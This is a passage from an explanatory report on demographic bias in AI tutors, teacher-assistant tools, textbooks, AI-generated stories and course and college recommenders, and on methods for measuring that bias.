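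The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because chance inflates the averages, as it does with ABROCA, so even a perfectly fair tutor would score above zero. Some gaps also changed direction. For example, DeepSeek-R1 broke problems into steps more often for one language group in chemistry and for the other in physics, which does not look like a consistent prejudice.

The published confidence intervals also need checking. DeepSeek-R1 on a bank of 907 maths problems and GPT-5 mini on 150 physics problems have the same r, 0.110, and the same interval, −0.034 to 0.253. Six times as many problems should normally give a much narrower interval.

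Simulated students are useful because their instructions stay the same whichever group the tutor's prompt mentions, and because no real children are exposed to biased teaching. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that simulated students differ from real ones in the mistakes they make, how long they persist and when they ask for help. A real student might also give up after a patronising reply, or ignore the tone and solve the problem anyway. The study therefore provides good evidence about how tutors' behaviour can change but only weak evidence about how much students would gain or lose.

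### Do the prompts resemble real use?

A teacher who wants comments on an essay is unlikely to type "The student is Black". Stating a characteristic such as race directly shows how a model uses that information, but it may exaggerate how differently the model treats students when a teacher pastes in an essay with a name at the top.

Tests that use names to signal identity have had mixed results. Tan and colleagues found weaker effects with names than with descriptions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical decisions, in which applications differed only by name and none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. But in Zhao and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest gaps when the prompt described the student, yet had a gap of 0.205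 in physics when the student's name suggested a different gender and ethnicity. That test used only four names (Michael, Jessica, Wei and Ji-Yoon), so the result may reflect those names more than the groups they were meant to represent.

The same medical paper cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues of 14.8 million prompts, which found that different cues for the same group changed models' replies in only partly overlapping ways. A model that passes an audit using names may therefore fail one using descriptions, or the reverse.

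Prompts that describe the student are more realistic for software that connects to a school's records. Tan and colleagues point out that such systems may hold data on students' disabilities, language status, past results and demographics, and could pass it to the model without the teacher typing anything. A school therefore needs to know what its software adds to the prompt. Removing that information would still leave the cues in the student's own writing.

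### When is adaptation stereotyping?

Good teachers adapt to their students, so a tutor isn't automatically unfair if it replies differently to two students. A student who is still learning English may need a word explained, and one with a reading disability may benefit from shorter sentences. Schools record these needs partly so that teachers will respond to them. But a tutor can't work out what a student needs to learn next from the student's race or family income.

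Even when a label describes a student's real need, a tutor can adapt to it badly. An English learner might benefit from comments on verb tenses, but in Tan and colleagues' study these came with fewer comments on evidence and reasoning. Leaving out advice about the argument gives the student less to learn from, and a tutor could instead put that advice into plainer English.

The essay study is stronger evidence of stereotyping than the studies of explanations because the model had a full piece of the student's writing, which is better evidence of ability than a label. If two identical essays get different comments about grammar, the student's grammar can't be the reason. In the studies of explanations, the model had no answers or marks from the student. A prompt that asks for an explanation suited to a low-income student's prior knowledge, without giving any information about that knowledge,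 encourages the model to guess.

The guess might be right on average but wrong for many individuals. For example, a Hindi-medium student at an IIT may benefit from simpler English but probably not from simpler physics, because the student has passed one of India's most competitive exams. An explanation that is too hard or too easy can hold a student back, but the harm from one that is too easy may be harder to notice because the student can't see what the tutor left out.

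*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) analysed 243,000 replies from six models that gave advice about students, and found that bias fell almost threefold when the prompts contained concrete data about the student instead of vague descriptions. This suggests that models use group membership partly to make up for missing information about the individual. A tutor that receives a student's recent answers and mistakes, without demographic details, should therefore be less likely to make assumptions based on group membership. An auditor can test whether better information reduces bias by giving the tutor descriptions of two students from different groups with the same record of right and wrong answers, then checking whether its explanations to them still differ.

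But ignoring identity altogether isn't always best. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* cites evidence that students, especially those from marginalised groups, do better with teachers they can relate to, but it doesn't settle when relatable teaching becomes stereotyping. Tan and colleagues cite surveys in which teachers want AI tools to respond to their students' identities, and argue that developers should state openly how a tool adapts so that teachers can judge it. Gupta and colleagues suggest offering explanations at several levels and letting students choose. This is a sensible default, because students who want a simpler version can ask for one without the software simplifying explanations for everyone from a poor family.

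### Tests of classroom products

Most of these studies tested general-purpose models, not the products that schools buy. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are older than the leading models in use in late 2026. Jadhav and colleagues cite comparisons of how models select students, in which the size and even the direction of bias changed between versions, so a result for one version can't be assumed to hold for the next.

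Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for children, tested AI assistants for teachers in 2025. It asked them for plans to help pupils with behaviour problems, and gave the pupils names associated with Black or white Americans. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), the assistants recommended more punitive measures for pupils with Black-associated names and more supportive measures for pupils with white-associated names. The assistants included MagicSchool, a popular set of AI tools for teachers, and Google's Gemini. Both companies said they could not reproduce the result, but Google switched off the shortcut that generated the plans.

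The companies' failure to reproduce the finding does not refute it, because replies vary between attempts and companies can change their products at any time. Outsiders could settle the matter more easily if both sides published their prompts and all the replies.

Education Week (2025) notes that teachers can miss subtle problems of this kind more easily than obvious stereotypes. A teacher normally asks for one plan for one pupil, and so doesn't see what the tool would have written for a pupil with another name.

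*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports a test of Khanmigo, the AI assistant made by the education non-profit Khan Academy. In July 2024, the researchers used it to write individualised education plans, which set out the support that American schools must give pupils with disabilities. Across three racial or ethnic groups, the share of plans that included small-group or one-to-one teaching ranged from 28% to 81%, and the share that suggested timers to keep the pupil on task ranged from 4% to 48%. Some measures did not differ, such as rewards for good behaviour, which every plan included. The percentages are consistent with only 20 to 25 plans per group, so the exact figures are unreliable. Differences this large would still matter if schools followed the plans.

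Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers not to use AI to write education or behaviour plans, because these require information gathered from several sources over a long time. Common Sense Media's later assessment of Gemini for schools (2026) still found that it could produce lesson plans with subtle biases and images that reinforce stereotypes.

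## How can prejudice in textbooks and other learning materials be detected?

Researchers detect prejudice in learning materials by counting who appears, using software to find out what those people do and which words surround them, classifying the faces in pictures, and asking trained readers to examine the text closely. Counting is fast and easy to repeat, but it can miss a stereotype that a reader would spot quickly. People disagree about how often a group should appear, and none of these methods can settle that question.

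Test makers can look for unfair questions in students' answers. A textbook leaves no such record, so the evidence has to come from its words and pictures. This invented passage from a primary-school reader shows what each method can find:

> Daniel designed the bridge. He tested a model and explained his results to the mayor. Anna admired it. She poured her guests some tea and thanked them for coming.

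### Counting who appears

Three words in the passage refer to a male (Daniel, he, his) and three to a female (Anna, she, her). The female share of gendered words is 50%, so the passage is balanced by this measure.

One way to detect gender bias in textbooks is to count male and female words. *Sexist textbooks* (Crawfurd, Saintis-Miller and Todd, 2024) did this for 1,255 English-language school textbooks from 34 countries, mostly collected from the websites of education ministries. A search for 68 male and 68 female nouns and pronouns found 178,142 male words and 82,113 female ones, a female share of 32%. Women and girls appeared less often than men and boys in 28 of the 34 countries. The female share was highest in home economics and lowest in religious studies and the humanities. The 32% figure gives more weight to long books, which tended to have fewer female words.

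Names are harder to count than pronouns. When Crawfurd and colleagues checked their name-finding software on five books, only 70% of the words it picked out were names, and it made more of these mistakes with female names than with male ones, so they left names out of the main count. Including them would raise the female share to 36%.

In *What We Teach about Race and Gender* (2023), Adukia, Eble and colleagues studied 1,130 American children's books that won or were runners-up for awards between 1923 and 2019. They compared "Mainstream" books, which the Newbery and Caldecott awards honour for literary or artistic merit, with "Diversity" books, whose awards highlight groups such as African Americans or people with disabilities. Female words made up 34% to 45% of gendered words in every collection except the books honoured for highlighting women and girls, where they made up 56%. Even there,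 the three famous people mentioned in the most books were John F. Kennedy, Martin Luther King and Jimmy Carter. Over 90% of the famous people in the Mainstream books were White.

The result of a word count also depends on the word list. Adukia and colleagues' female list includes "maid" and "housekeeper", so a book full of female servants would score well on female representation.

### Recording what people do

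A dependency parser is a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, including which noun is the subject of each verb and which noun each adjective describes. For the bridge passage, it would list "designed", "tested" and "explained" for Daniel, and "admired", "poured" and "thanked" for Anna. Each is the subject of three verbs, so even a count of how often each person acts would miss the stereotype, which is in the choice of verbs.

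The textbooks from 34 countries show a similar pattern. About 71% of female words and 70% of male words were subjects rather than objects. But verbs such as "bake" and "cook" appeared mostly with female words, and "rule", "guide" and "order" with male ones. Among adjectives, "married", "beautiful" and "quiet" were used more with female words, and "powerful", "rich" and "wise" more with male words.

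These lists show only the most lopsided words. To measure the overall difference, Crawfurd and colleagues used a dictionary in which people had rated more than 20,000 words for how positive, active and dominant they seem. Words describing females were more positive by 0.07 standard deviations, and words describing males were more active by 0.04 and more dominant by 0.08. The researchers conclude that the books portray women and girls as more passive, but on average the difference is tiny.

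They also counted which jobs appeared in the same sentence as a gendered word. Of the 20 most common jobs, only nurse and domestic help appeared more often with female words. However, male words were twice as common overall, so most jobs would appear more often with male words even if the books assigned jobs without stereotyping. The method also counts "he went to the doctor" as a mention of a male doctor. Jobs that appeared with female words were slightly more likely to be professional or managerial than those that appeared with male words, though not in South Asia.

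Lucy, Demszky and colleagues applied similar methods to race in *Content Analysis of Textbooks via Natural Language Processing* (2020), a study of 15 American history textbooks widely used in Texas between 2015 and 2017. The famous people mentioned most often were nearly all White men, and the books rarely discussed Latinx people. The researchers also used a dictionary that rates verbs by how much power and agency they give the subject, and found that Black people tended to be the subjects of verbs low in both.

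A low score for verb power is hard to interpret in a history book. The verbs used for Black people may describe slavery accurately, or the book may have left out those who led revolts, ran newspapers and held office. Someone has to read the chapters to find out which.

### Measuring associations with word embeddings

Word embeddings can pick up associations that no single sentence states. They are lists of numbers like those used to compare tutors' feedback, but with one list for each word. A program adjusts the numbers until it can predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word, so words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar lists. Crawfurd and colleagues used 300 numbers per word and compared the lists by cosine similarity:

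cosine similarity = (sum of the products of matching numbers) / (length of list A × length of list B)

The length of a list here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with "leader" at (4, 3), "he" at (3, 4) and "she" at (0, 5). All three have a length of 5. The similarity between "leader" and "he" is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and between "leader" and "she" it is (0 + 15) / 25 = 0.60. Subtracting the male figure from the female one gives −0.36, so "leader" is more closely associated with "he" than with "she".

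In the real textbooks, almost every word about work or achievement was associated more with males, and every word about home or appearance more with females. The strongest male associations were with "leader", "authority" and "powerful", and the strongest female ones were with "wedding", "slim" and "cousins". Crawfurd and colleagues report that the history textbooks in Texas followed the same pattern for home and achievement.

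Embeddings need a lot of text. Crawfurd and colleagues cite advice to use at least 1.5 million words, which only ten of their 34 countries had. The average book in their collection has about 30,000 words, so a school can't use embeddings to check a single textbook.

Embeddings also can't distinguish a book that endorses an idea from one that reports it. In both "The law barred women from owning property" and "Women should not own property", the word "women" appears near much the same words.

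Peng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Bias Assessment in AI-Generated Educational Content Using CEAT Framework*, applied a related test to AI-written lessons for training tutors. In this test, the numbers representing a word depend on the sentence it appears in. They had a language model choose the words to compare, and its choices matched hand-picked ones almost perfectly (correlation 0.993). Software can apparently choose the words instead of people, but the correlation doesn't show that either set of words captures the prejudice a student would encounter.

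### Classifying faces and skin colour

Adukia and colleagues also analysed the pictures in their award-winning books, in four steps:

1. Find the faces. Over 80% of the images in a sample were drawings, and the best existing face detectors had learned only from photographs. The researchers therefore trained a detector on 5,403 illustrated faces that they had labelled by hand. In tests, 93% of the faces it found were real, but it missed nearly a quarter of all faces.
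2. Separate the skin from the eyes, mouth and background, sort its pixels into five groups of similar colours, discard the two smallest groups and average the rest.
3. Score the average from 0 (darkest) to 100 (lightest).
4. Have another model guess the character's race, sex and age.

Characters in the Mainstream books had lighter skin than those in the Diversity books, even among characters the software assigned to the same race. The mix of skin tones in Mainstream books from the 2010s resembled that in Diversity books from the 1970s. In both collections, children had lighter skin than adults, and Adukia and colleagues know of no definitive biological reason for this.

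Women and girls also appeared more often in the pictures than in the text. In the Mainstream books, 39% to 51% of faces were female, depending on the decade. One explanation the researchers offer is that illustrators add female figures to make the books look equal while the stories remain about males. This is plausible, but the comparison is between a count of words and a model's predictions about drawings. The model was trained on photographs labelled by people and had only two categories for sex. If it classifies drawn boys with long hair as girls, some of the gap is an error. The skin-colour findings are more reliable because they are based on the colours on the page.

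### Close reading with a coding scheme

Human readers can judge what a passage means. To make their judgements comparable, researchers give them a coding scheme, which is a list of questions with fixed answers. For the bridge passage, the questions and answers might be:

| Question | Daniel | Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Does the character solve a problem? | Yes | No |
| Does the character show expert knowledge? | Yes | No |
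| Does the character serve or look after others? | No | Yes |

Close reading can reveal a stereotype in a passage that appears balanced by counts alone. But one passage is weak evidence about a whole book, because a character stereotyped on one page may be portrayed differently on the next. Coders should therefore apply the scheme to the whole book or to a random sample of pages.

At least two people should code the same pages independently. Suppose two coders judge whether each of 100 passages contains a stereotype, and they agree on 90. If each of them finds stereotypes in only 10% of passages, they would agree on 82 by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this in much the same way as kappa. Here the coders disagree on 10 passages and chance would produce 18 disagreements, so alpha is about 1 − 10/18, or 0.44. With alpha this low, the coders probably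 need clearer definitions and another practice round.

Coders can agree with one another and still miss the same biases. Adukia and colleagues noticed that their coders' identities affected how they classified the race of characters in pictures. Norms also differ by place. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes a workshop in which teachers in Hawai'i designed tools for checking AI-made teaching materials. The workshop's worksheet includes misappropriation as well as stereotyping among its examples of bias. Counting faces or pronouns could miss a lesson that misuses a Hawaiian tradition, and a reviewer from elsewhere might miss it too.

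Older books often follow the earlier norm of using "he" for people in general, which could make them look more male than their authors intended. Adukia and colleagues tested this by counting only characters' first names, and males still outnumbered females.

The main drawback of close reading is the time it takes. Adukia and colleagues estimate that coding their 162,872 pages by hand would have taken over 16,000 hours. Most earlier studies covered between a few dozen and two hundred books, and the few larger ones looked only at features such as covers, titles or main characters. A sensible compromise is to use software to choose which chapters people should read.

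Software can select the wrong passages, though. A good lesson about racism may quote a segregation law or a slave owner's letter, and a classifier that looks for hostile language will flag it. The same classifier may pass a caption that calls enslaved people "workers", because nothing in it sounds hostile.

Omission is even harder to detect, because a group that never appears has no verbs, adjectives or faces to analyse. Asian and Latinx women were so rare among the famous people in the award-winning books that Adukia and colleagues could hardly compare them with other groups. Their word lists and image software also had no category for non-binary people, so these tools would not detect their absence. To find omissions, a reviewer needs an independent list of the people, events and groups that the course should cover.

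### Learning materials written by AI

Researchers can run counterfactual tests on AI-written materials, which they can't do with printed books. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, asked 16 language models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words, addressed to either a daughter or a son. They also varied the family's country of origin and the storyteller, and requested five stories for each combination. This gave them 62,873 usable stories, in which they counted several types of words:

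| Type of word | Frequency in stories for sons, compared with daughters |
|---|---|
| Assertiveness | +18.9% |
| Ability | +13.0% |
| Agency (pursuing goals) | +8.5% |
| Family | −3.7% |
| Communion (caring for and connecting with others) | −6.7% |
| Sociability | −14.4% |

In all 15 models with enough stories to analyse, the balance between communion and agency shifted towards agency when the story was for a son, although in one model the shift could have been due to chance. The shift was small. Based on the totals, stories for sons averaged about half an agency word more than stories for daughters. Nobody would notice that difference in a single story, and the study did not test whether it affects children who hear hundreds.

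The word counts cover every character in a story, so they can't show whether the hero or another character was assertive. Three human reviewers compared 50 pairs of stories. Their judgements were consistent with one another, but matched the word counts better for some qualities than for others. Career words appeared only 320 times in the whole collection, and three models never used one, so there were too few to compare.

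Researchers can also run the test in reverse, from trait to gender. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) puts a stereotyped trait such as "over-emotional" in the prompt for a children's story and checks which gender the model gives the character.

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, left gender out of the prompt altogether. They had six models continue a story in which a bear, cat or other talking animal sets off for a farm, kitchen, river or store. They then compared the pronouns in 23,800 stories with those in 1,327 continuations by people:

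| How the story refers to the animal | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|
| He | 40.6% | 39.9% |
| She | 2.2% | 13.4% |
| It, they, or no pronoun | 57.2% | 46.7% |

The models used "he" about as often as people did, but mostly replaced "she" with "it" or the animal's name. The comparison is rough because the people were readers of one data-journalism site and wrote only about a trip to the river. Over half of the few female animals in the AI stories were cats. GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the study, used "he" in 65% of its stories, the highest share of the six models.

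Apart from Common Sense Media's assessment of Gemini, there is less evidence about lesson plans and illustrations. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026), researchers had AI make images for teaching and assign students to project teams. Both tasks could produce patterns that favoured particular genders, nationalities or skin tones.

Some teachers catch problems before a lesson. *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), which reports interviews with educators, describes one who found that an AI tool failed to generate content about non-white people. The teacher used it anyway and asked the class why this happened. Others chose to limit their use of language models. Turning a fault into a lesson can work when the fault is that obvious, but a class would have nothing to discuss if the fault were a difference of half a word per story.

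### What should fair representation mean?

Every count needs a benchmark. Adukia and colleagues often use population shares, but say the "optimal" level of representation is a normative question beyond the scope of their paper.

The result of comparing the people in books with population shares depends on which population is used. Over 90% of famous people in the Mainstream books are White, while about 60% of Americans in 2019 were White and not Latinx. Because those books go back to 1923, when the country was much whiter, it is fairer to compare each decade's books with that decade's population. That comparison still shows that Black and Latinx people were under-represented, although Black famous people have moved closer to parity in the last three decades. Population shares also do little to ensure that small groups are included. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a book with 30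 characters could leave it out and still be close to the group's population share.

History textbooks can instead be judged by their accuracy, but an accurate book can still leave women out through its choice of topics. All 55 delegates to the convention that wrote the American constitution were men, and a textbook shouldn't suggest otherwise. Accuracy gives less guidance on how many pages the convention should get compared with farm work, schooling or family life. Lucy and colleagues found that political topics were more prominent than social ones in the Texas textbooks.

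Stories and maths problems usually have no historical record to match, but an author could still defend male engineers and female nurses as a picture of society as it is. There is some evidence that textbooks do reflect their societies. Crawfurd and colleagues found that, among the 34 countries, those scoring one standard deviation higher on an index of women's legal rights had a female share of gendered words 5 to 6 percentage points higher, after allowing for national income. But the researchers used books they could find online, which may not be typical. *School textbooks low and middle income countries are overwhelmingly sexist*, a summary of the study by the think tank Center for Global Development, complains that many books paid for by donors or governments are not freely available for analysis.

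The Wire's *Lessons in Inequality* reports that a follow-up in India found surprisingly little connection between how states' textbooks represent women and local attitudes. Nine of the 19 states use the same national textbooks, which would weaken any connection. The weak connection also shows that a government can give children books that differ from local norms, for better or worse.

Others think that children's books should widen what children can imagine. A librarian and bookseller told Adukia and colleagues that people in both jobs want to give each child "both a mirror and a window", meaning characters like themselves and views of other lives. Crawfurd and colleagues describe a study in Bangladesh in which children who received gender-sensitive stories were more likely to agree that boys and girls should both do chores and play football. They acknowledge that evidence of such effects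 is limited, but the evidence gives authors a reason to do more than show society as it is.

The two studies of AI stories also use different standards. Muthukumarana and colleagues hold that when nothing is known about a child's interests, changing the child's gender should not systematically narrow the abilities, activities or roles in the story. Finkley and colleagues object to stories that avoid gender, because women and girls can disappear from them, and want models to spread gender more equally across characters. A model could meet only the first standard by telling every child the same stories about boys, or only the second by writing about equal numbers of boys and girls but reserving tea parties for daughters' stories.

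Different kinds of material need different standards. Writers of maths books have little reason to depart from an even split between male and female characters, both in the pronouns and in the skilled jobs. A history book needs a specialist to judge which people and events are missing, and a reading book made for one community needs reviewers from that community. Whoever commissions the check should choose the standard before seeing the results, as with the pass mark in an audit of a model.

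## Why is bias in course and college recommendations hard to see?

Each student sees only their own list of suggestions, and nobody knows what they would have chosen from a different one. If the system never suggests a computing course to a woman, she can't see that anything is missing, and her college has no wrong prediction to count. To find the bias, auditors have to compare the lists that whole groups of students receive, or submit invented applicant profiles and see what the system recommends.

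### How past choices become suggestions

The usual way to recommend courses is collaborative filtering, which suggests what similar students chose. If two students both took statistics and economics, and one went on to take computing, the system may suggest computing to the other. Many versions give every student and every course a short list of numbers, then adjust the numbers until they reproduce past ratings:

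predicted rating = sum of (student's number × course's matching number) + student's adjustment + course's adjustment

The two adjustments account for students who rate everything highly and courses that everyone likes. The program calculates all these numbers from students' behaviour, so they can reflect gender even if the data have no gender column.

Suppose men and women at Harbour College choose between computing and psychology, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women take computing. A system that recommends each group's most common choice will recommend computing to every man and psychology to every woman. The gap between men and women in computing grows from 20 percentage points in the students' choices to 100 in the system's recommendations.

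An accuracy test would not detect this. The suggestions match the past choices of 60% of the men and 60% of the women, so the system is equally accurate for both. Recommending computing to everyone would match only 50% of choices, so a developer who chooses by accuracy will pick the stereotyped system. Real recommenders offer several courses and use each student's own history, which should reduce the effect.

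Suggestions also change the data. If a fifth of next year's students take whatever the system suggests and the rest choose as before, 68% of men and 32% of women will take computing. The next version of the system will learn from those choices, and the enrolment records won't show who followed a suggestion. *A Survey on Fairness-aware Recommender Systems* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a loop of data collection, training and feedback, in which a bias from one round can grow in the next.

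Yao and Huang (2017), in *New Fairness Metrics for Recommendation that Embrace Differences*, point out that most collaborative filtering assumes ratings are missing at random. But if few women have rated a computing course because the system rarely showed it to them, their ratings are not missing at random. The system may then underestimate how much women would like the course and keep showing it to few of them.

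### Fairness to students

A recommender can be fair to students by predicting each group's preferences equally well, or by giving each group an equal opportunity to see a course. Yao and Huang's measures are about accuracy. Suppose women would give a course 4.0 out of 5 on average and the system predicts 3.4, while men would give it 4.2 and the system predicts 4.3. The predictions are 0.6 too low for women and 0.1 too high for men:

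| Measure | What it compares between the groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value unfairness | Errors, with their direction | 0.7 |
| Absolute unfairness | Size of the errors | 0.5 |
| Underestimation unfairness | How far predictions are too low | 0.6 |
| Overestimation unfairness | How far predictions are too high | 0.1 |
| Non-parity (an older measure) | The predictions themselves | 0.9 |

For the first four measures, the system's overall score is the average across all courses. Absolute unfairness can be zero even when predictions are biased, for example if they are 0.5 too low for women and 0.5 too high for men. Non-parity counts the real difference in taste, 0.2 here, as unfair. Underestimation is probably the most useful measure for course advice, since a missing suggestion usually does more harm than an unwanted one.

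Yao and Huang tested the measures on 400 simulated students and 300 simulated courses. Most of the women did not enjoy science and technology courses and rated only about a fifth of them. Training the model to reduce value unfairness as well as error cut value unfairness from 0.649 to 0.245 and error from 0.317 to 0.130. Training it to reduce non-parity instead left the error about the same and made value unfairness slightly worse. On real film ratings, however, the same method cut value unfairness only from 0.234 to 0.223, so a college shouldn't expect gains as large as those in the simulation.

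Polyzou, Kalantzi and Karypis (2021), in *FaiREO*, start from what students get to see. Their first condition is that each group receives its fair share of a course's recommendations:

recommendations of the course to the group / all recommendations of the course ≈ the group's fair share

By default, the fair share is the group's share of the student body. If women are half of Harbour's students and the system recommends computing 1,000 times, about 500 of those recommendations should go to women. A department can also set its own targets. The second condition is that each group's suggestions stay about as good as its highest-scoring courses would have been, so that equal opportunity doesn't lead to poor advice for any group.

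Polyzou and colleagues tried this on synthetic data and records from the University of Minnesota, using programs that swap courses between students' lists until the balance improves. Opportunities became much more equal, but the suggestions lost some quality. Part of that loss may not be real, because the study measured quality with the recommender's own scores, which it assumes are accurate. If past stereotypes have lowered women's scores for computing courses, adding those courses to women's lists will count as a loss even when it is good advice.

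The two approaches differ in how they treat past preferences. Yao and Huang think equal proportions are appropriate only when preferences are unrelated to characteristics such as gender, and in practice they often are related. Polyzou and colleagues see past enrolments as partly a product of stereotypes, which equal exposure could help to correct. Students lose very little by seeing one more course on a list, so equal exposure seems a sensible default for those who are still exploring. It is harder to defend when the system makes only one suggestion, or when one group more often lacks the prerequisites.

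Group figures can also hide individuals who get poor recommendations. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that recommenders can be fair between groups and still very unfair to individual users. *Equality of Learning Opportunity via Individual Fairness in Personalized Recommendations* (2020) proposed reordering each learner's recommended courses to meet principles the platform wants to guarantee for everyone, such as course quality and manageability.

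### Fairness to teachers

A recommender also affects whose courses learners notice. In *Enabling Cross-continent Provider Fairness in Educational Recommender Systems*, Gómez, Zhang and colleagues studied 12,472 online courses with about 1.3 million ratings from 298,644 learners. North American teachers offered 53% of the courses and received 58% of the ratings, while Asian teachers offered 10% and received 5%.

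They used two measures, visibility and exposure. Visibility is the share of all recommendations that go to a group's courses. Exposure also weights each recommendation by its position, because people notice the top of a list more. An item's weight is 1/log₂(position + 1), so first place counts 1, second 0.63 and third 0.5. Subtracting the group's share of courses or ratings from either measure shows whether the system favours the group.

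Recommending the most popular courses gave courses by North American teachers about 72% of recommendations and those by African and South American teachers none. The most accurate personalised method did much better, but whether it was fair depends on the benchmark. It gave Asian teachers' courses 4% of recommendations, close to their 5% share of ratings but far below their 10% share of all courses. Matching recommendations to ratings favours courses that learners have liked, but also those that earlier systems promoted.

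Some of the imbalance comes from language rather than prejudice. Learners in Portugal and Brazil mostly took Portuguese-language courses from their own country. Teachers in Oceania, who mostly teach in English, received a larger share of ratings than of courses. Recommending an equal mix of courses from each continent to everyone would give some learners courses in languages they don't understand.

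To correct the gaps, Gómez and colleagues had each method produce 100 candidate courses per learner, who would see 20 of them. A second program then swapped in courses from under-represented continents, starting with the swaps that lowered the predicted ratings least. This nearly closed the gaps in visibility and exposure, with little loss of accuracy. They measured accuracy against past ratings, though, so the test doesn't show whether learners would have liked the new lists.

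Gómez, Contreras and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Bringing Equity to Coarse and Fine-Grained Provider Groups*, that balancing large groups can leave smaller groups within them under-recommended. For instance, a continent could get its full share of recommendations while one of its countries gets almost none.

### College advice from language models

Students can now ask a chatbot where to apply instead of using a recommender. Researchers check this advice with persona audits, which are counterfactual tests with invented applicants. An early example, *Dissecting Bias of ChatGPT in College Major Recommendations* (2023), found significant differences in the subjects ChatGPT suggested to school pupils with different profiles.

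In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) invented 360 applicants by combining 40 nationalities, three genders (male, female and transgender) and three economic classes. Each applicant asked for three universities with master's programmes "where I have a good chance of acceptance". The researchers sent each request ten times to each of three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B.

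They scored each university's reputation from its place in the 2024 QS world rankings:

reputation = (1,200 − rank) / 1,199

First place scores 1, and a university ranked below 1,200 or not ranked at all scores 0. These are the average scores by the applicant's stated financial background:

| Model | High-class | Moderate-class | Low-class | Drop from high to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.904 | 0.846 | 0.793 | 12% |
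| Gemma | 0.654 | 0.571 | 0.551 | 16% |
| Mistral | 0.964 | 0.670 | 0.573 | 41% |

Mistral's scores correspond to a drop from about 44th place to 513th, but the typical suggestion may not have dropped that far, because a single unranked university lowers the average sharply. For example, two universities in 44th place and one unranked would average 0.64. When the prompt gave only the applicant's class, Mistral most often suggested Stanford to high-class applicants and the University of Texas at Austin, which is also highly regarded, to low-class ones.

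Gender affected which subjects the models suggested. When the prompt gave only gender, Llama and Gemma most often suggested gender studies to transgender applicants, and Mistral most often suggested social work. Women and transgender applicants still got many social-policy suggestions when the prompt described a strong background in engineering. This is better evidence of stereotyping than the results for class, because the applicant's degree should have determined the subject.

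Depending on the model, between 52% and 80% of suggestions were for universities in the United States or the United Kingdom. Asking for universities accessible from the applicant's region did not reliably help. It lowered the average reputation score for all three models, which still scored zero for coverage of universities in India and Brazil.

These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but newer ones also respond to class. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini Flash 3.5, which acted as school counsellors and rated students' college prospects on a four-point scale. When the prompt included almost no other information, the models rated low-income students 0.42 points lower on average than someone described only as "a student", and affluent students 0.47 points higher. They also rated African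 American girls 0.37 points higher than "a student", so the models don't simply copy the low expectations that researchers have found among teachers.

Adding grades and attendance to the prompt cut the effect of economic background, averaged across all kinds of advice, from 0.31 points to 0.08. Shailya and colleagues' basic prompt gave no grades, so their results probably overstate the effect of economic background on advice to applicants who describe their record in detail. A student who doesn't know what to include in the prompt may get more stereotyped advice.

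Persona audits usually query a model through its programming interface, and the answers may differ from those students see in the app. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbots' shopping advice, found that for the same question, the app and the programming interface shared on average only 12% of their source websites for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini. The recommended products also often changed when the researchers repeated a request. College advice may be more stable, but an auditor should ask each question several times in the app that students use to check.

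### When a cheaper suggestion is good advice

Suggesting less prestigious universities to an applicant who mentions a low income is not necessarily biased. The applicant may want the answer to take income into account. An expensive university is a poor suggestion for someone who can't pay, and some universities consider ability to pay in admissions.

A university's rank is a poor guide to its price. A highly ranked university may offer a full scholarship, and a low-ranked one may charge a foreign student more than they can afford. Price can also depend on where the applicant lives. The University of Texas, for example, charges Texas residents much less than other students. Low income is also weak evidence that an applicant has worse grades. A model that suggests weaker universities because an applicant has a low income uses income as a proxy for ability, and the applicant may never learn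 about better universities where they could have won a place.

Shailya and colleagues' measure of accessibility can't show which was happening. It uses the distance between the capitals of the student's and the university's countries, penalizes distance more steeply for poorer applicants, and leaves out fees and scholarships. The published scores don't fit the formula either. For a high-class applicant, even a university on the opposite side of the world should score about 0.135, but Gemma's average was 0.125.

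*A Hybrid Machine Learning Approach for Graduate Admission Prediction* (2026) describes a recommender that handles money more openly, because applicants can see and change the budget it uses. When an applicant's chosen university rejects them, the recommender looks for others that offer the same programme and fit the applicant's grades, budget and preferred countries, then ranks these mainly by the predicted chance of admission. A chatbot could do something similar by asking what the student can pay and listing scholarships alongside cheaper universities. An auditor could test for bias by giving two applicants the same grades and budget and changing only their stated class.

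### Students may prefer the biased version

Companies often judge a recommender by whether people like its suggestions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, tested whether this measure would favour a fairer system. They built two recommenders of college subjects from the interests of 16,619 Facebook users. The gender-aware version based its suggestions on the choices of users of the same gender. For the debiased version, they took the list of numbers representing each user's interests and removed the average difference between women's and men's lists.

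They then gave 202 students at an American university three suggestions each, from one version or the other. The gender-aware version suggested computer science only to men, while the debiased one suggested it to men and women about equally often. Students said whether they would consider each subject, and their answers were scored 1 for "yes", 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for "no". The average score was 0.372 for the gender-aware suggestions and 0.279 for the debiased ones.

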